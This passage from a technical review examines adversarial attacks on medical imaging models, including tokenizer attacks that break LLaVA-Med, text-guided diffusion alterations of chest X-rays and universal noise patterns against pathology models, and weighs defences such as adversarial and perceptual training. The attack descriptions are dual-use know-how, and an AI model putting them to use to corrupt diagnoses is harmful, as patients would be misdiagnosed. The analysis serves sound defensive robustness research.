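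The label-free attack also worked on LLaVA-Med, a system that uses MedITok to answer questions about medical images. Loughzali and colleagues tested the attack on 99 questions about image type or body part that LLaVA-Med had answered correctly. At 8/255, it got only 1% of them right. A milder version of the attack, which stopped soon after crossing the boundary, also changed about 100% of the codes but left 98% of the answers correct. The number of changed codes is therefore a poor measure of harm, and a defence that keeps more codes unchanged won't necessarily protect the diagnosis. Loughzali and colleagues didn't test any defence on LLaVA-Med.

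For the defences, they split 256 images per dataset into 128 for training and 128 for reporting results. They fine-tuned the encoder, the decoder, or both, on cached adversarial images. The table gives mean AUC over the three datasets, and its last three columns show AUC under the label-free attack at 8/255.

| Tokenizer | Path | No attack | Undefended | Encoder tuned | Decoder tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
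| VQ-16 | Reconstruction | 0.942 | 0.760 | 0.740 | 0.896 |
| VQ-16 | Token | 0.871 | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.728 |
| MedITok | Reconstruction | 0.947 | 0.697 | 0.720 | 0.869 |
| MedITok | Token | 0.913 | 0.104 | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| UniTok | Reconstruction | 0.937 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.890 |
| UniTok | Token | 0.903 | 0.409 | 0.653 | 0.409 |
| FSQ | Reconstruction | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.881 |
| FSQ | Token | 0.786 | 0.596 | 0.630 | 0.596 |

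Tuning the decoder helped on the reconstruction path. It couldn't help on the token path, which doesn't use the decoder.

Loughzali and colleagues then ran BPDA through the whole reconstruction path, using the straight-through estimate for the quantizer. In static tests, where the attack did not account for the defence, the fine-tuned defences had AUCs of 0.858 to 0.996. Under BPDA, AUC fell to about zero for the three tokenizers with learned codebooks. With FSQ, it was between 0.014 and 0.781 on the retinal and skin images.

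The tuned encoder had a mean AUC of 0.800 to 0.915 against the objective it was trained on. Its AUC fell to about zero on the learned-codebook tokenizers, and to between 0.234 and 0.264 on FSQ, under both BPDA and a Carlini-Wagner attack that training hadn't used. By contrast, the PGD-trained ResNet in the kidney-cancer study kept most of its protection against other attack algorithms within the same perturbation limit. The encoder's Carlini-Wagner test also changed the threat model by limiting the Euclidean distance instead of the largest change to a pixel.

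### Where the range of 0.800 to 0.915 comes from

That range looks inconsistent with the table, where MedITok's tuned encoder has a token-path AUC of 0.125. The study doesn't state which path or limits the range covers, but its other results rule out some possibilities.

If the range averages results for the label-free attack over all five limits in the study, from 0.5/255 to 8/255, it can't describe the token path. MedITok would average only 0.755 on that path even if it had kept its clean AUC of 0.913 at the four smaller limits. The reconstruction path fits much better, because the four undefended tokenizers average between 0.83 and 0.91 on it over the same limits and datasets.

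The range could also refer to the milder attack on the token path, where the undefended tokenizers had AUCs of 0.764 to 0.886 at 2/255. On either reading, undefended tokenizers score about as well as the tuned encoder, so the high figures are little evidence that the training worked.

### Separating cached training from quantization

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the gains in static tests came from obfuscated gradients, but their results don't fully establish this. The label-free attack works on the vectors before quantization, so it doesn't need a gradient through the rounding step. It probably did little damage on the reconstruction path because it pushes vectors away from their codes rather than towards a wrong diagnosis. BPDA both targeted the diagnosis and estimated the gradient through the quantizer, so comparing the two attacks doesn't separate the effect of the target from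 the effect of the gradient estimate.

The attack that used labels had already reduced AUC to nearly zero on the undefended reconstruction path. The similar result under BPDA shows that cached training gave almost no protection against an attacker who targets the diagnosis, at least on the learned-codebook tokenizers. That result doesn't show how much of the apparent protection came from gradient masking.

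The token path gives clearer evidence about cached training because its classifier reads the vectors before quantization, so quantization can't hide any gradients there. Tuning the encoder raised AUC by 0.24 on UniTok but by only 0.02 to 0.03 on the other three. Cached training therefore helped little in most cases, even against the kind of attack used in training.

Quantization doesn't rule out robustness. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned UniTok's encoder on everyday photographs from ImageNet, recomputing the attacks during training. They tested it with AutoAttack, using the straight-through estimate to pass gradients through the quantizer. The original tokenizer had 67.3% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and 0% under attack at 2/255. After training at 8/255, accuracy was 58.3% on clean photographs, 40.3%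 under attack at 2/255 and 23.6% at 4/255.

We can't attribute the whole difference between the two studies to fresh attacks, because they also used different images, training objectives and classification paths. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained on more than a million photographs, while Loughzali and colleagues had 128 images per dataset. With batches of 32, Loughzali and colleagues' encoder received at most 160 updates, and training could stop after 12. Isolating the effect of caching would require training the same encoder on the same images for the same number of updates, once with stored attacks and once with fresh ones, which Loughzali and colleagues didn't do.

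Their samples are also small, and they give no confidence intervals. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.75 on 128 images, half of them diseased, has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08. Testing both models on the same images makes the estimated difference between them more precise, but gains of 0.02 or 0.03 could still be noise, while the falls to nearly zero are too large to be noise.

The strongest token-path result came from adding random noise to the pixels, which raised MedITok's AUC under the label-free attack from 0.104 to 0.828. This result needs a further test because the study reports no adaptive attack on that defence, such as one that averages the gradients over many draws of the noise.

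### Warning signs and what they prove

Several patterns in the results can show that an attack is working badly.

| Warning sign | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attack missed errors | Whether masking or poor settings caused this |
| FGSM beats PGD | PGD got stuck or had bad settings | Whether the model is at fault |
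| Success doesn't reach 100% as ε grows | The attack fails even where errors must exist | How many errors lie within the original limit |
| More steps or restarts raise success | The shorter attack stopped too soon | Whether the longer attack finds every error |

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the first sign strong evidence of masking, but it isn't conclusive. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square could also beat white-box attacks on standard adversarially trained models, including PGD-trained ones, which Athalye and colleagues believe don't mask their gradients. A poor result from Square doesn't rule out masking either, because randomised defences often defeat gradient-free attacks.

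The second sign doesn't detect catastrophic overfitting, in which PGD succeeds and FGSM fails. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore also treats a large gap in favour of multi-step attacks as a sign that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide for attacks. FGSM results are then misleading, but PGD's aren't necessarily wrong. Evaluators should check the gap in both directions.

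The third sign is easy to check on a two-class X-ray model. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of ε = 0.5 lets an attacker turn every film into the same flat grey. The model must then give every film the same answer, so if half the films show a pneumothorax, a perfect attack leaves at most 50% accuracy. A higher figure means the attack is failing. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the attack works at smaller limits, where errors are harder to find. A success rate that falls as ε grows is a related warning. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports erratic results of this kind on an undefended network, so this pattern doesn't show that a defence caused the problem.

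The fourth sign can be absent when the defence masks gradients completely. In the rounding example, a thousand PGD steps do no better than ten because every gradient is zero. Restarts help there, since 20 random starts would find an error about half the time. An image has far more dimensions than that example, so random starts are much less likely to land on an error. If random noise fools a model where PGD failed, PGD has missed an error.

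One of the simplest checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is to run the same attack on an undefended model, though the paper calls its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. In the tokenizer study, undefended AUCs on the reconstruction path were still 0.697 to 0.856 under the label-free attack at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while the attack that used labels cut them to nearly zero at 2/255. The label-free attack was therefore too weak on that path to show whether a defence worked.

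## Testing alterations of a different kind

Most of the attacks so far limited how much each pixel could change. An attacker has no reason to stay within that limit if a larger change would also go unnoticed and not alter the correct reading. Medical images allow many such changes, because exposure, positioning and image processing vary from one scan to the next.

### A brighter film

Suppose an adversarially trained model withstands every alteration within 4/255, or four grey levels. An attacker then brightens a film by an amount that increases gradually from 8 levels at the top to 16 at the bottom. Every pixel changes by at least twice the limit, but a radiologist still sees the same pneumothorax. As with the earlier film that had a shadow in one corner, the model's success within the limit doesn't guarantee that it will withstand this alteration.

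Whether the model fails depends on what it measures. A pneumothorax makes part of the chest look darker, and a model could detect that in at least two ways. It could check whether the affected lung is darker than a fixed level, or much darker than the other lung. Suppose the film passes the first check by 10 grey levels and the second by 6.

| What the model checks | Margin | Most that a 4-level attack can remove | What the brightening removes |
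|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness of the affected lung | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Difference between the two lungs | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The model that checks average brightness withstands every attack within the limit but misses the pneumothorax on the brightened film. The model that compares the lungs is unaffected when both are brightened equally, but an attacker can brighten one lung by 4 levels and darken the other by 4, which changes the difference between them by 8 levels and exceeds the model's 6-level margin. Robustness to either alteration therefore doesn't imply robustness to the other.

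Moving an image can exceed a limit on pixel changes by even more. A radiologist wouldn't notice if a film shifted sideways by one pixel, but at the edge of a rib, where the grey level jumps from 40 to 200, that shift changes a pixel by 160 levels.

Papers often call an attack "unseen" after a much smaller change, in how they measure the size of the alteration. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a defence that cleans images before classification. After tuning on $L_\infty$ attacks, its best version kept 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an $L_1$ limit, which caps the sum of all pixel changes, and 73.6% under an $L_2$ limit. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also trains on $L_\infty$ attacks and tests on the other two measures, as well as on ordinary image corruptions. An $L_2$ limit of 1 lets an attacker change a single colour value across its full range, so these are real tests. But the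 attacker is still adding a pattern to the pixels, so the results give little evidence about brightening or moving the image.

### Alterations that suit medical images

| Alteration | What the attacker adjusts | How it could change the correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image | The instructions to a generator that redraws the scan | The generator adds or removes a finding |
| Smooth intensity field | Brightness across the image | A faint shadow disappears |
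| Geometric change | Position, rotation or local stretching | A heart or nodule changes its measured size |
| Ultrasound speckle | The grain of the image, often near a boundary | Nobody can trace the real boundary any more |
| Removed or altered frequencies | Detail at a chosen scale | Tiny calcifications vanish |
| Texture-constrained change | Pixels or frequencies, with texture statistics held close to the original | A small lesion disappears without much effect on the statistics |

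AdvDrop, an attack in the kidney-cancer study, removes frequencies from the scan. The last column of the table matters much more for these alterations than for pixel attacks, because a generator that redraws the whole scan can hide a tumour from a radiologist, while a change of one grey level can hardly do so.

### Steering an image generator with text

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, tested adversarial training against generated images. Their attack uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that turns noise into pictures under the guidance of a text prompt. It works in five steps:

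1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a smaller array of numbers, $z_0$.
2. The attacker mixes in random noise $\eta$, giving $z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$, where a smaller $\alpha_t$ means more noise.
3. Stable Diffusion estimates the noise, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology". Here t is an invented word whose meaning the attacker can adjust.
4. The attacker subtracts the estimated noise $\hat\eta$ and decodes the result into an X-ray.
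5. A disease classifier scores that X-ray, and the attacker uses the gradient to adjust the text encoder. The generator and the classifier stay fixed.

Working through the subtraction shows where the alteration comes from. If $\hat z_0$ is the array after step 4, then

$$\hat z_0 - z_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\,(\eta - \hat\eta)$$

The alteration is the generator's error in estimating the noise, scaled up when there was more noise to remove. The attacker uses the text to push that error in a harmful direction. The formula doesn't limit how much any pixel can change.

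The attacker pushes a classifier for a single disease, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), towards the opposite answer. The attacker tries to make a classifier with 15 labels miss every disease the image shows, while a penalty discourages visible differences. The table gives AUC for three networks, none of them adversarially trained.

| Task | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | Text-guided |
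|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| 15 labels | DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| 15 labels | ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| 15 labels | EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

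The text-guided attack did the most damage in every row, but the pixel attacks were probably far weaker than they should have been. PGD normally ruins an undefended network's performance, but here it lowered one ResNet's AUC by only 0.011, even though its noise was visible. FGSM also beat PGD in three of the six rows, which is a warning sign of a badly run attack. Pal and colleagues give no perturbation limit or number of steps for either attack, so the table doesn't show that text-guided attacks are stronger than well-run pixel attacks.

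The study also lacks an easy control, which is to run the same steps with an ordinary prompt. Stable Diffusion never estimates the noise perfectly, so passing an X-ray through it changes the image even if nobody has tuned the prompt. Some of the drop in AUC could come from this redrawing, and the control would measure how much.

It is also unclear which images the AUC covers. Pal and colleagues write that they kept the successful adversarial images for evaluation. On the atelectasis task, an attack succeeds if a diseased film scores below 0.5 or a healthy film scores above 0.5. If the test set held only successes, every healthy film would outrank every diseased one and the AUC would be zero. The reported AUCs range from 0.389 to 0.565, so the test set presumably included other images too, in unknown proportions.

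### A small gain from adversarial training

Pal and colleagues then retrained a classifier on data that was 50% or 75% adversarial samples. The undefended figures match those of the 15-label EfficientNet, which had an AUC of 0.799 on clean images. The last column gives the share of the lost AUC that retraining recovered.

| Attack | Undefended | 50% adversarial | 75% adversarial | Recovered at 75% |
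|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.581 | 21% |
| PGD | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.599 | 34% |
| CW | 0.508 | 0.575 | 0.599 | 31% |
| Text-guided | 0.444 | 0.494 | 0.536 | 26% |

Smoothing the images or compressing them as JPEGs did less, raising AUC under the text-guided attack to only 0.458 and 0.465.

The training images were probably text-guided. Pal and colleagues describe them only as "generated adversarial samples", but they use the same notation for them as for the text-guided images, and their stated aim was robustness to diffusion-based alterations. If the training images were text-guided, the bottom row tests the kind of alteration the model trained on, and the other three rows test new kinds. If they came from pixel attacks instead, the reverse is true.

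They also don't say whether they generated new attack images for the retrained classifier. If they reused the images made for the original classifier, some of the improvement could come from the change in weights alone. That might explain why all four attacks lost a roughly similar share of their effect, whatever the model had trained on. The study therefore can't establish whether robustness carried over from one kind of alteration to another.

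The hardened classifier's AUC of 0.536 was barely better than chance. This is a poor result whether or not the test reused a set of images, since reused images would usually have made the test easier.

### When the correct reading changes too

If a generator erases a collapsed lung and the classifier then outputs "no finding", counting that as a successful attack treats a correct output as an error. Suppose an attack changes the model's output on 80 of 100 films, and a radiologist's reading also changes on 26 of those 80. The attack then has 54 valid successes. The GAN-altered mammograms had the same problem, since one generator removed the visible tumours.

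Pal and colleagues found that a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the 15-label task. The adversarial training results come from the 15-label task, so the 73.8% figure applies to them.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that for one disease the true diagnosis flips on 26.2% of the diseased films and 26.2% of the healthy ones. A perfect classifier would read every altered film correctly, but the researchers would score it against the original labels. Given one film labelled diseased and one labelled healthy, it would rank them correctly when neither diagnosis had flipped (54% of pairs) and tie them when exactly one had (39%). Ties count half, so its AUC would be about 0.74, and it would appear to have failed substantially despite making no errors.

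A changed reading may involve only one of the 15 labels, so the real effect on the average AUC should be smaller. Changed readings can't explain a fall to 0.444 on their own, but they could make the gap between 0.536 and the clean 0.799 look wider than it is.

Changed diagnoses would also make some training labels wrong. If the adversarial samples were text-guided images and 26.2% of them no longer matched their labels, the version with 75% adversarial samples would have had wrong labels on about a fifth of its training data.

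The 73.8% figure is uncertain. Pal and colleagues call their assessment initial and recommend repeating it with several radiologists and measuring how well they agree. They don't report how often the clinician would read the same unaltered film differently a second time. With 15 possible findings, that could happen fairly often, so some of the 26.2% may be ordinary inconsistency.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, included that comparison in a benchmark of everyday photographs. They had four people label each photograph, clean or altered, and took the majority vote. The raters were right on 95.4% of clean photographs and 91.2% of altered ones. One alteration, "Glitch", which splits an image into bars and shifts their colours, proved too severe. Raters were right on only 80.2% of the photographs altered this way and judged 16% of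 them too corrupted to label.

### Do texture limits rule out attacks?

Automatic similarity scores can't show that an altered image still supports the same diagnosis, though they are cheaper than radiologists. Removing a small nodule changes very few pixels, so the image would still score as nearly identical. The scores can still be useful for limiting the attacker. In *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026) required altered images to keep nearly the same texture, structure and pixel statistics as real ones. They adjusted each image's frequency components instead of its pixels, and searched for alterations with a particle swarm, which moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far.

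When the radiomic distance had to stay at or below 0.05, the attacks consistently failed. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that radiomic realism sets an intrinsic limit on adversarial images. That conclusion is too strong, because their particle swarm search used no gradients and may have missed alterations that would have succeeded. When Kaufmann and colleagues searched for their own alterations, accuracy was still 74.1% after 1,000 random tries per image, while a gradient-based search cut it to 7.2%. A particle swarm should do better than random tries, but a gradient-based attack under the same limit on radiomic distance would be a much stronger test.

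This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Pal and colleagues' result, since they used gradients and measured similarity in other ways. Calculating the radiomic distance of their altered X-rays would show whether they exceed the 0.05 limit. The radiomic study's abstract doesn't mention an adversarially trained model, so it provides no evidence on whether adversarial training helps against texture-constrained attacks.

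### Speckle in thyroid ultrasound

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) attacked a network that outlines thyroid nodules. They measured its accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

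Their attacker could submit images and see the predicted outlines, up to 500 times per clip. One attack amplified speckle, the natural grain of ultrasound, near the edge of the outline. It lowered the average Dice coefficient on 31 test nodules from 0.76 to 0.47. Another attack disturbed the image's middle frequencies, which contain much of the tissue texture, and lowered the average to 0.65. The speckle attack's largest pixel change averaged 0.27 of the full range, or about 69 grey levels. Even so, its images were closer to the originals than the frequency attack's by a standard similarity score. A limit of 4/255 on pixel changes would have excluded both attacks.

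Dietrich and McShannon tested three defences that process the image or average several predictions, but no adversarially trained model. The defences recovered 28% to 36% of the accuracy lost to speckle. None significantly improved the Dice coefficient under the frequency attack, although with only 31 nodules the study could have missed a small benefit. They ran the attacks only once, on the undefended network, so even the gains against speckle were measured against attacks that were not adapted to the defences.

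Speckle near a nodule's boundary could also affect the test's validity. The correct outline is whatever a radiologist would draw, and heavy grain could make that harder to judge. The similarity score of 0.94 doesn't measure this effect, so a radiologist would have to outline the nodules again on the altered images.

### One noise pattern for many pathology models

A pathology foundation model is a large network, trained on huge numbers of tissue images, that turns each image into a list of features for smaller classifiers to use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked these features in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*. They searched for a single noise pattern that would change each image's features as much as possible. This was an ordinary pixel attack, but its limit of 20 grey levels per pixel was well above those used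 in most adversarial training of medical imaging models.

The pattern, made for a model called UNI2-h, lowered that model's accuracy in classifying nine types of colon tissue from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to guessing. It also lowered the accuracy of Virchow2 from 97.2% to 25.5% and of Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%, although it was made without access to either model. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect.

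Wang and colleagues propose adversarial training with such patterns as a defence, but didn't test an adversarially trained model. The proposal is reasonable, because retraining reduced the effect of smaller universal patterns in the studies by Hirano's group. The defences Wang and colleagues did test worked poorly. Blurring the images restored much of the accuracy until they designed a new pattern that accounted for the blur. "Robustness tokens", extra inputs trained to stabilise a model's features, raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack to only 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%.

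The pattern also contains dark specks that resemble cell nuclei. Wang and colleagues suggest that these specks help the pattern fool many models, because all of them rely on nuclei. Pathologists rely on nuclei too, so they would need to confirm that the specks don't alter their own readings.

### Benchmarks on everyday photographs

Because so few medical studies test adversarially trained models on new kinds of alteration, the best evidence comes from tests on everyday photographs. Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark has eight main alterations, including elastic warping, changes to JPEG compression, pixelation and artificial snow. For each one, PGD adjusts the alteration's settings, such as the direction of the warp at each point, rather than changing the pixels directly. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet.

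| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 4/255 | Elastic warp | JPEG | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ attacks | 54.5 | 38.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, $L_2$ attacks | 56.1 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 39.7 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base, $L_\infty$ attacks | 76.8 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 52.6 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 42.6 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

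Adversarial training helped only a little against alterations it hadn't covered. $L_\infty$ training raised ResNet-50's average from 1.6% to 10.0%, while its accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 0% to 38.9%. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled photographs, had the highest average without any adversarial training. But two stronger versions of PGD from AutoAttack cut its accuracy under the pixel attack from 15.3% to 0%. The benchmark's other attacks also depend on PGD, so stronger versions of them might lower DINOv2's average too.

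When Kaufmann and colleagues applied their alterations with random settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 was right 55.2% of the time and the $L_\infty$-trained one 40.6%. The adversarially trained model did better only when an attacker chose the worst settings. A hospital that tests such a model on blurred or noisy scans is therefore not measuring how well it withstands attacks.

Raising the training limit can also make a model less robust to other kinds of attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the original version of the benchmark, trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with $L_\infty$ limits of up to 32 grey levels. They scored each model's accuracy under an attack relative to the best accuracy achievable by training on that attack. As the limit rose from 4 levels to 32, the score against $L_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over six other kinds of attack fell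 from 42.3 to 31.8. Even the lowest-scoring of these adversarially trained models did better on those six than an undefended model, which scored 14.0.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in 706 models built to be robust. They used six new attacks, including larger pixel limits, colour shifts and warps. Average accuracy under these attacks was 18 to 42 percentage points lower than under the training attack, depending on the dataset and the type of training. One CIFAR-10 model had 70.7% accuracy under the training attack and averaged 35.8% under the new ones, while another had 53.8% and 46.2%. A developer who chose between them using only the training attack would have picked the model that did worse on average under the new attacks.

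Li and colleagues report that robustness to pixel-limited attacks correlates poorly with robustness to other kinds of attack. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two do correlate among adversarially trained models. The two groups tested different models and alterations, so they could both be right. Under either finding, a developer would still need to test a model on new types of alteration.

Averages like these hide a model's weakest point, which is what an attacker would look for. The $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 averaged 10.0% over the eight alterations but only 0.7% on the one that overlays coloured shapes. Dai et al. (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of these attacks. That is less alarming if people could no longer recognise the images at the greatest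 strengths.

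## Choosing a training method when the model fails

The choice of training method depends on which test the model failed. A model that resists stored attacks but not regenerated ones needs to be trained on attacks recomputed during training. If the model fails only against a different attack algorithm with the same perturbation limit, the training attack was probably too weak, and the developer should give it more steps or a different loss before trying a more complex method. A model that fails on brightened or warped films needs a method that covers more than one kind of alteration.

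### After a failed regenerated test

On-the-fly PGD training attacks each film $x$ using the current weights and then updates the weights on the attacked film $x^*$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*, y)$$

Here η is the learning rate. This method worked for the CT model of Balli and colleagues after retraining in rounds had failed. By the earlier calculation, it takes twelve times as long as ordinary training, but Dong and colleagues found that an epoch for classification took only 3.3 times as long on retinal photographs and 3.8 times as long on skin images. For networks that outline lesions or lungs, an epoch took nearly 11 times as long.

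TRADES is the main alternative. PGD training lowers the loss on the attacked film, while TRADES lowers the loss on the clean film and adds a penalty if an attack can change the predicted probabilities $p$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\right]$$

$S(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of the film. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If an attack lowers the probability of pneumothorax from 0.9 to 0.6, the penalty is 0.23 before weighting. A model that output 0.5 for every film would have no penalty, so the first term is needed to keep the model accurate. The developer uses β to balance accuracy on unaltered films against stability.

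Both methods rely on future attacks staying within the training limit. The table gives Dong and colleagues' accuracy percentages for each method, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Images | Network | PGD, clean | PGD, attacked | TRADES, clean | TRADES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | ResNet-18 | 46.7 | 28.3 | 44.6 | 12.5 |
| Retina | MobileNetV2 | 44.9 | 24.2 | 43.6 | 25.0 |
| Retina | Wide-ResNet | 57.9 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 42.8 |
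| Skin | ResNet-18 | 52.0 | 20.9 | 52.9 | 12.7 |
| Skin | MobileNetV2 | 50.6 | 23.2 | 51.3 | 23.7 |
| Skin | Wide-ResNet | 62.4 | 31.8 | 63.1 | 32.3 |

TRADES did slightly better under attack than PGD training on two networks and much worse on ResNet-18. A poorly chosen β could explain the gap on ResNet-18, but we can't confirm this from these results. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger Wide-ResNet improved PGD training by 11 to 13 points, far more than TRADES gained over PGD on any network. A developer with computing time to spare should probably try a larger network first.

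### Training on several kinds of attack

When a model fails against a new type of attack, adding that type to training can't always fix the problem, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. A simplified version of their argument uses films with one strong sign of disease and 10,000 faint ones. The strong sign has a value of +1 on a pneumothorax film and −1 on a healthy film. The faint signs vary a lot at random, but average +0.02 on a pneumothorax film and −0.02 on a healthy film.

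Suppose one attacker can change each sign by up to 0.04. This attacker can shift the faint signs of a pneumothorax film from an average of +0.02 to −0.02, leaving the strong sign at +1. A second attacker can change the signs by a total of 2, which is enough to move a healthy film's strong sign from −1 to +1. Both altered films now have a strong sign of +1 and faint signs averaging −0.02, but only one of the patients has a pneumothorax. Any model that classifies one film correctly gets the other wrong, so no model can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks.

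Real images are much more complicated, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, so the proof doesn't mean that X-ray models face the same barrier. They did find a milder conflict on real photographs. They tried two ways of training on attacks $A_1, \dots, A_n$:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} L(\theta, A_i(x), y), \qquad L_{\text{max}} = \max_i L(\theta, A_i(x), y)$$

Average training is suitable when an attacker is equally likely to use any attack on the list, and worst-case training when the attacker picks the most damaging attack for each image. Both methods compute every attack for every image, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks on the list.

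One experiment on CIFAR-10 tested networks against pixel changes of up to 4/255 and against small rotations and shifts. A network trained only on pixel attacks had 71.0% accuracy against them, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose either kind of attack. Average training raised the 8.7% to 65.2%, and worst-case training raised it to 65.7%. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a weaker pixel attack on the same image, even though the network had trained on both kinds of attack.

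Training on several attacks worked less well on handwritten digits, where the attacks had three different limits on pixel changes. Accuracy was only about 50%, partly because the networks had learned to mask their gradients for two of the three limits. This happened even though the training used strong multi-step attacks, so a developer who trains on several attacks should also test with one that uses no gradients.

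### Perceptual adversarial training

A list of attacks can't include one that nobody has thought of. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the list with a single limit on how different an image looks. They run the original and the altered image through a network, collect the normalised outputs of its layers into a long vector $\phi$, and measure

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

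Perceptual adversarial training then solves the usual min-max problem over all images $x'$ with $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$. The network that measures this distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one, such as the early image classifier AlexNet. The method assumes that future attacks will keep this distance small, however much they change the pixels.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. "Any of four" means the attacker may use either of two pixel limits, a warp or a change of colours. The last column gives accuracy against an attack designed for the perceptual limit.

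| Training | Clean | Pixels, 8/255 | Warp | Recolour | Any of four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 86.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| All four, worst case | 84.0 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
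| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks but did at least as well against them as training on all four. The AlexNet version withstood warps 64.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% after PGD training. However, its accuracy was 20 points lower on pixel attacks and 15 points lower on clean images.

The results in the last column are concerning because perceptual training is meant to protect against attacks within this limit. Training used a faster, weaker version of the attack, and accuracy was at most 9.8% under the full version. *R-LPIPS* (2023) also reports that a perceptually trained network is highly vulnerable when the attacker uses a hardened network instead to measure visual difference.

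A developer would also have to check the distance before using it on medical images. Laidlaw and colleagues validated it with online workers who saw two everyday photographs for a second each and decided whether they were the same, but a radiologist may spend minutes on one film. Removing a small nodule might barely change the distance, as with other similarity scores, so some training images could carry the wrong label.

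### Keeping the outputs steady

Another approach keeps the ordinary pixel attack and penalises how far it can move the model's raw class scores, $h$. Variation regularization adds the largest gap between the scores of any two attacked versions of an image. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, compare each attacked version with the clean image instead:

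$$L(\theta, x^*, y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in S(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2$$

This is close to TRADES, but it uses a distance between scores instead of a divergence between probabilities. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference in loss between two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the scores, plus a sampling error. The penalty lowers the known attack's part of that sum. The other part depends on the new attack, which the developer doesn't have, so the method assumes that scores that hold steady under one attack will also hold steady under others.

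The tests used CIFAR-10 and networks trained only on attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The average and worst-case results cover twelve kinds of attack, eleven of which were not used in training.

| Penalty | Clean | Pixels, 8/255 | Warp | Average of twelve | Worst of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| Two attacked versions | 82.6 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 50.5 | 5.1 |
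| Attacked and clean | 83.2 | 51.5 | 19.5 | 50.0 | 5.5 |
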